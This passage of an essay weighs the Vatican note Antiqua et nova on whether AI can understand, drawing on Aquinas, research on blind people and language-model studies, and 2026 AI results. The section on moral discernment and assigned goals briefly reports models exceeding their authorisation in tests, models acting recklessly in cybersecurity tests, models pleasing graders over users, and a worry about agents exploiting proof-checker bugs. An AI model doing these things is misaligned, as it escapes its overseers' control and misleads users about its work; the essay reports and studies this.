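3. A language model has no living body, and God has not given it ideas as he gives them to angels.

Conclusion: a language model has no ideas of things, and so does not understand them.

This version allows for angels and for the dead, and Aquinas's texts support it surprisingly well. He considers the objection that angels, whose minds are stronger than ours, must be able to abstract ideas from material things. He replies that no amount of power would enable them to do so, because imagination is the necessary stage between a thing and a concept, and angels have none. An angel to whom God had given no ideas could therefore never work out what a stone was. A defender of this version can make the same argument about a language model of any size.

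The most likely objection to the first premise is that minds can also learn from other people. Nearly everything people now know about Napoleon came from books and teachers, and a language model learns from the same books. Aquinas answers this in his discussion of how people learn. He says that when we want to help someone understand, we offer examples, and the learner forms mental images from them. If he is right, teaching works only on someone who has already sensed something. For example, a reader who has been cold can draw on that experience to understand a book about Napoleon's retreat from Moscow.

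An opponent could also say that engineers give a model a stock of ideas when they make it, as God does for an angel. But Aquinas thinks God can give an angel the idea of a horse because God made horses and had the idea of them first. Engineers have only what people have written, drawn and photographed. How well this record can substitute for God's idea depends on how much information about horses it contains, which experiments can help to determine.

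The second premise is the weak one. A robot with cameras and touch sensors takes in information from the things around it. Aquinas would deny that it senses anything, because he regards sensing as an act of body and soul together. But on that view the robot cannot sense because it lacks a soul, so a defender of the argument is no longer arguing from what bodies contribute to learning.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

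Aquinas supports his account of learning with an example that researchers can check, a man blind from birth. If the soul came with ideas already in it, he argues, this man would have the idea of colour, but he "can have no knowledge of colors". Aquinas uses the example twice, against Plato, who thought people are born with knowledge, and against the Persian philosopher Avicenna, who thought ideas come to us from a separate intellect.

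If knowledge of colour includes knowing how colours relate to one another, Aquinas was wrong about this. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, know that colours form a circle, and can reason about the causes and effects of colour. They learn this from what other people say. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* adds that blind and sighted people agree most about natural things, such as bananas, and objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs.

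*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes some gaps in its summary of earlier work. In one study, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another, all but a few blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but the blind participants didn't use colour when asked to sort the items into groups.

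These findings bear on the claim that nothing can understand from recorded data alone, because blind people have to learn about colour from others. A critic of the note will say that words can evidently convey a good deal about a sense the learner has never had. A defender will say that blind people still have touch, hearing, hunger and pain, and learn about colour with the help of all of these. On this view, understanding may survive the loss of one sense, but not the loss of all bodily experience. A blind person who knows that red is close to orange also still doesn't know what red looks like.

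Both replies are fair. The evidence fits the dicasteries' phrase "fullness of understanding" better than Aquinas's "no knowledge", because blind people have partial knowledge of colour. It does not bear on whether something without a body could understand, since all the participants had bodies.

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* uses evidence from blindness to challenge Aristotle's idea, which Aquinas adopted, that nobody thinks without mental images. Blind people don't appear to lack concepts, and they may understand grammatically difficult sentences better than sighted people do. But mental images need not be visual. Someone who has never seen a cup can remember how one feels in the hand, so Aristotle could still be right that thinking requires some kind of mental image.

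### What four models knew about flowers

Language models provide a more extreme test, because some of them have learned only from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, all from 2023 or earlier.

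People and models rated each word on 18 scales. For "flower", for example, they rated how exciting or calming it is, how much people experience it by smell, and how much they experience it by moving the torso. Each model completed the ratings four times. The models kept replying to the original instructions for the questions about the body that they had no biological body and could not experience the words, so the researchers instead asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. The study therefore measured how well a model can report what people experience, which a model could in principle do well without experiencing anything.

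The researchers then compared how closely each model agreed with individual people and how closely people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of cases in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less than people did.

| Kind of question | Example | Cases in which the model did as well as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | How exciting or calming is it? | 16 of 28 |
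| Sensory | How much do people experience it by smell? | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | How much do people experience it with the torso? | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 had all six successes on the sensory and motor questions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the average human ranking and 0 means none, it scored 0.93 for whether a word is good or bad, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movements.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales that people associate with sight, including those for touch and for how easy a thing is to imagine. The strength of a scale's association with sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. The companies don't publish enough about how they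 trained these models to establish that the images caused the difference.

A defender can cite these results in support of the modest form of the claim about recorded data. Text does leave something out, especially about things that closely involve the body. Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about how they move than about what they see, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. They also point out that models need far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. By one estimate, a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3.

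A critic can reply that the gap was a matter of degree and seems to have narrowed when the models were given pictures. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 had a body, so if pictures improved GPT-4's answers about touch, at least part of what the text-only models lacked was information that recorded data, such as photographs, could supply. The models' slow learning is a real difference from people, but they may still come to understand.

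The study also bears on the claim about human beings, because Xu and colleagues cite evidence that damage to the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, impairs people's handling of words for actions. This evidence is stronger than most, since the usual experiments show only that the motor cortex becomes active when people read such words. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* explains that this activity might be necessary for understanding, helpful but not necessary, or neither. For example, someone who reads "kick" might picture a kick because they have already understood the word. The dicasteries need to show only that the activity helps, because they say that people *normally* know through the body.

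### What newer models do

The 2023 models are now old. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on abstract words such as "justice". In the first test, each model listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 nouns, as people had done in an earlier study. Asked about "art", a person might think of a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe.

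Another model sorted the answers into four categories: things people sense or do, feelings and inner states, social matters, and mere associations between words. Sorting by hand gave almost the same results. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. Chlapanis and colleagues then measured whether models and people drew on the same categories for the same words. The best model reached a correlation of about 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The people in the earlier study had responded to German words and the models to English translations, which may explain a little of the gap. But a second experiment, with different words and categories, gave similar correlations, 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did not reliably do better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

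The result changed when the researchers directly asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion or to touch. The best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for humans, and on this task larger models did do better. The researchers also found features inside Google's Gemma models that tracked categories such as the sensory and the social. When they strengthened these features, the model gave more answers of the matching kind.

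So the models have much of the information but don't use it as people do. A defender might compare them to someone who has read a great deal about grief but never lost anybody. He can answer questions about grief correctly, but when somebody mentions a funeral, he thinks of a definition before he feels anything. This difference supports the dicasteries' view that learning from records differs from growing up, but it doesn't show that the models fail to understand justice. Two judges can both know what justice is even if the word makes one think of a courtroom and the other think of "fairness".

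In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026), Wu, Conde and colleagues tried to close the gap without giving a model any senses. They further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of how people experience words through the senses and movement. The English training set covered 2,358 words. They then checked whether the model arranged other words as people do, for instance by putting words that people experience in similar ways close together. Its agreement with people rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

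The models also improved on ratings they had not been trained on. A version trained only on Dutch ratings for the senses reached 0.577 on English words, and it also improved on movement, from 0.105 to 0.345. For the word "shouter", the original model gave much the same rating to every sense and body part, while the version trained in English correctly picked out hearing and the mouth. However, a version that Wu and colleagues trained on questions and answers instead of ratings rated words little better than the original.

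A critic can now say that a model doesn't need a body to sort words by bodily experience much as people do. Anyone who cited the poor ratings of 2023 as proof that AI needs a body would have to reconsider. But a defender can reply that people with bodies supplied the ratings used in training, so the model was still learning from recorded human experience, as paragraph 31 says AI does. Training on questions also didn't carry over to ratings. That looks more like preparation for a particular test than like understanding, because a child who has tasted a lemon can show what they know in different ways, such as saying it is sour, pulling a face, or rating it out of ten.

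### Robots

None of these studies gave a model a body. Xu and colleagues look forward to models that learn from sensors and act on the world, and mention RT-2, a Google model that controls a robot. An experiment bearing directly on the note would compare two copies of the same model, one of which had also spent months pushing, lifting and dropping things. Researchers could test both on words for movement and on physical problems new to both, such as where a heavy man should sit on a seesaw.

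If the copy with the robot did much better, a defender could say that experience had supplied something missing from the records. But a machine would have gained that experience, so the claim about recorded data would count against chatbots but not against AI in general, and the dicasteries need the broader conclusion. If the two copies did equally well, a critic could say that the records already contained enough, at least for problems of that kind.

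A defender might still say that the robot understands nothing because it isn't alive and nothing matters to it. That may be a good reason to doubt that the robot feels anything, but it is harder to argue from this that the robot doesn't understand levers, at least for a Catholic, because Aquinas held that angels understand such things perfectly without living bodies.

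## Whether the note's description of AI has held up

AI has changed a great deal since the dicasteries published *Antiqua et nova* in January 2025. The note makes some claims about AI at any date and others only about the systems of that time. Newer systems can make the second kind out of date without showing that they were wrong, but the Vatican's English text doesn't always make clear which kind a claim is.

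| Statement about AI | Paragraph | Limited to present systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Systems are typically narrow, and most rely on statistical inference | 8 | Yes ("most contemporary AI systems") |
| It can perform tasks but not think | 12 | No |
| It is confined to a logical-mathematical framework | 31 | No (the limits are "inherent") |
| It cannot replicate moral discernment | 32 | Yes ("currently") |
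| It does not have full moral causality | 44 | No |
| It ultimately pursues goals that humans assigned | 45 | Unclear, though the dicasteries add that human control may diminish |
| It cannot experience empathy | 61 | No ("no AI application") |

### Narrow systems

In paragraph 8, the dicasteries describe "narrow AI" systems, each typically built for a limited job such as translating or predicting a storm's path. In paragraph 9, they contrast these with the AGI that many researchers hope to build. Much of the AI that people now use fits neither category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a new model, describes one system that writes software, analyses scientific data, fills in tax forms, designs circuit boards and formats legal documents. Paragraph 8 was somewhat dated even when it appeared, because ChatGPT could already translate, answer questions and classify images.

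A model might do all these jobs only because its makers trained it on each one. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can cope with something new. People can solve every game, but the player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal, predict what each move will do and make a plan.

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup in September. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in November, according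 to ARC Prize results included in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Both models did far better on a setup adapted to OpenAI's systems, where GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, stresses that the perfect score required this setup. The setups differ mainly in memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model on the standard setup carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning. The standard score therefore likely understates how well these models reason, though keeping good notes is also a useful skill.

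"Narrow" is therefore the wrong word for the leading systems of late 2026, although many narrow systems are still in use. The dicasteries can accept this correction without changing their argument, because they say in footnote 10 that even AGI would be only functional.

### Statistics and deduction

Antiqua et Nova seems inconsistent about the role of logic in AI. Paragraph 8 says that most current systems rely on statistical inference "rather than logical deduction", but paragraph 31 says that AI is confined to a "logical-mathematical framework".

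The two statements are consistent if they describe different levels of the same system. A weather service's computer does exact mathematical calculations to produce a statistical forecast, such as a 70% chance of rain. A language model likewise multiplies and adds numbers by fixed rules to work out how likely each possible next piece of text is.

On this reading, paragraph 31 is true of present systems, but we can infer little from it about what they can do, because the same kind of arithmetic can produce a forecast, a sonnet or a letter of condolence. If the dicasteries mean that AI can deal only with subjects that people can put into formulas, the sonnet and the letter are counterexamples. If they mean that AI reasons only by formal logic, they contradict paragraph 8.

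A harder test of paragraph 8 came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are up to a given number. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far that estimate can be from the true count.

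Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, instead of an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks whether each step follows logically from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results.

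The maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers each come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

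This was the second such result that autumn. Computational Complexity (2026) reported that in September OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and had written its results fully in Lean.

A defender of paragraph 8 could say that Claude only guessed at the steps of the Riemann proof and that Lean did the deducing. The objection is partly right. If each of the 17 million lines independently had a 99.999% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 1 in 10^74. Nobody could guess such a proof in one attempt, but a program that can check each piece as it writes can discard the bad ones and try again. However, Lean only accepts or rejects the steps it receives. Something else has to propose steps that lead to the theorem, and most valid steps in mathematics don't lead to interesting results.

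GPT-6 Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 also looks like deduction, though it used no proof checker. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down the mechanics of an unfamiliar game as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to track the game and plan its moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result vindicating, but adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is and that little is known about how the system works.

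Paragraph 8 can still be right about how a language model chooses its words, but many readers will take its phrase "rather than logical deduction" to mean that such a system can't carry out a long deduction, which is now false.

### A proof that nobody can read

The Riemann proof fits the dicasteries' distinction between *ratio* and *intellectus* surprisingly well. It consists of a vast number of small steps, and so far no person has grasped the whole. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Romero says we now know the hypothesis is true but not how or why. Earlier in the year, Klowden and Tao had predicted correct proofs without insight.

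The unreadable pages show only that people lack the insight, so a defender of the note can't use them to show that Claude had the steps without the understanding. A page of Chinese means nothing to someone who can't read Chinese, but its author may understand it perfectly well.

How Alpöge and Claude found the proof is more relevant. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the work, starting in an easier area of mathematics and moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. When a human mathematician makes a good suggestion before anyone can justify it, we usually call it insight. Claude's suggestion may have come from something similar, or from trying combinations of known ideas until one worked. We can't tell which from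 the finished proof. Because Alpöge steered the search, the proof also isn't evidence of what Claude could have done alone.

### Moral discernment

In paragraph 32, the dicasteries write that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". Companies already test one part of moral discernment, which is whether models respect limits. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond what they were authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

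Other results are less reassuring. Mowshowitz quotes figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which gave GPT-6.2 Astra 37.6% for alignment on a test of professional work, up from a previous best of 9.3%. Much of the improvement came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz himself thinks the model has very high intelligence and "very low wisdom". He says it can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

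These tests mostly measure whether a model stays within bounds, and the dicasteries mean more than that by discernment. In paragraph 39, they describe a person who listens to conscience, judges with prudence and looks for the good that is possible in each situation. Suppose a program that handles a clinic's insurance claims detects that a patient's two prescriptions could kill her if taken together. It must ask the manager before sharing anyone's records, and the manager is away until Monday. Waiting until Monday might earn the program a good score on a test of asking permission, but a program with good moral judgement would find a way to warn somebody today.

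Even a program that handled every such case well might not satisfy the dicasteries. The word "currently" suggests that a later system could replicate discernment. If discernment means making decisions as good as a wise person's, researchers can test for it. But paragraph 39 adds that only the human, not the machine, can be self-aware enough to follow the voice of conscience. If discernment requires a conscience in that sense, good decisions will never be enough, and "currently" is out of place. If it requires only good decisions, the note's claim that AI cannot currently replicate it still looks right at the end of 2026, at least for judging reliably what a situation calls for, though the evidence is thin.

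### Assigned goals

Paragraph 45 says that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", even when nobody can reconstruct the paths they follow. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some of its models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly during cybersecurity tests. This is compatible with paragraph 45, because the models were still pursuing goals that humans had assigned.

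It is harder to say what counts as assigning a goal. During training, engineers reward a model for answers that a grader approves of, and users later ask it for something else. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. Similarly, a school may want its pupils to learn French, but its marking may teach some of them only how to please the examiner, a goal no teacher set.

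In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, recalls a similar worry among people who work on Lean. Some wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean instead of working out a proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to.

Models can also do useful things that nobody requested. Anthropic describes an earlier occasion when Claude failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but found a different new result, an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude then volunteered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them.

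The word "ultimately" makes the statement in paragraph 45 very hard to refute, because one can trace anything a trained system does to somebody's decision to build it, train it or give it a task. It also makes the statement less useful for predicting what a system will do next. The dicasteries more helpfully warn that people may lose some control over AI as it learns more independently, and the evidence of 2026 gives them no reason to withdraw that warning.

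### Evidence from inside a model

The dicasteries can accept all these corrections and still say that AI does not think, because they hold that behaviour doesn't settle the question. The Riemann proof shows that they have a point. Lean's checkers accept a valid proof whoever wrote it and however the author found it, so passing them establishes the theorem but is not evidence that the author understood it.

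Researchers can still test the claim in some ways, though. The dicasteries fault the Turing test for ignoring how a machine produces its answers (11), and researchers can study that process.

In the seesaw example, the girl sits a metre and a half from the pivot, and her father, who is three times as heavy, should sit half a metre from it. A model might give the right answer because it has seen many similar problems, or it might represent the two weights and the girl's distance internally and combine them by the law of the lever. Researchers could look for the part of the model that represents her distance and change its value from one and a half metres to three, leaving the question unchanged. If the model uses the law, it should now put the father a metre from the pivot. If it has only memorised the answer, it will probably still say half a metre, or produce nonsense.

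If the model answered correctly about many different levers, that would be good evidence that it uses a general rule, and it would answer a defender who says that AI only associates words with one another. It would not show that the model has experienced a seesaw or cares about the people on one.

Such experiments are easier if each neuron, one of the many simple units in a neural network, stands for a single concept, because researchers can then see more easily what the model represents. But whether a neuron stands for one concept or several doesn't show whether the model understands anything. A smoke alarm detects only one thing and doesn't understand fire, and a person can understand triangles whether or not any single cell in her brain responds only to triangles.

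A defender might also want to know whether a model can distinguish what it knows from what merely sounds right. Good behaviour alone would not settle this, because a model that declines a question it would have got wrong may have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, or it may have some internal measure of whether it knows the answer. To find out, researchers would have to look for such a measure and test whether changing it made the model more or less likely to guess.

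Defenders of the note will disagree about how much this evidence could prove. Someone who argues from AI's lack of a body could accept that a model partly understands levers and still say that it lacks the fuller understanding people get from living. Feser could not accept even a partial understanding, because he holds that no physical process is definite enough to count as using the law of the lever rather than another rule that has matched it in every case so far. The seesaw experiment would therefore not affect his objection, and an opponent would have to find a fault in his argument to change his mind.

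Findings about AI could challenge the dicasteries' view more easily than Feser's, because the dicasteries rely on a description of how AI works, which researchers can check. On one reading of footnote 10, every process inside a machine is merely functional, so no discovery about those processes could count as evidence of thought. But the dicasteries would then need an argument like Feser's to show why, and they don't give one. If a model turned out to form general concepts, apply them to new cases and notice when it didn't know something, the dicasteries would have to explain what was still missing from its thinking.
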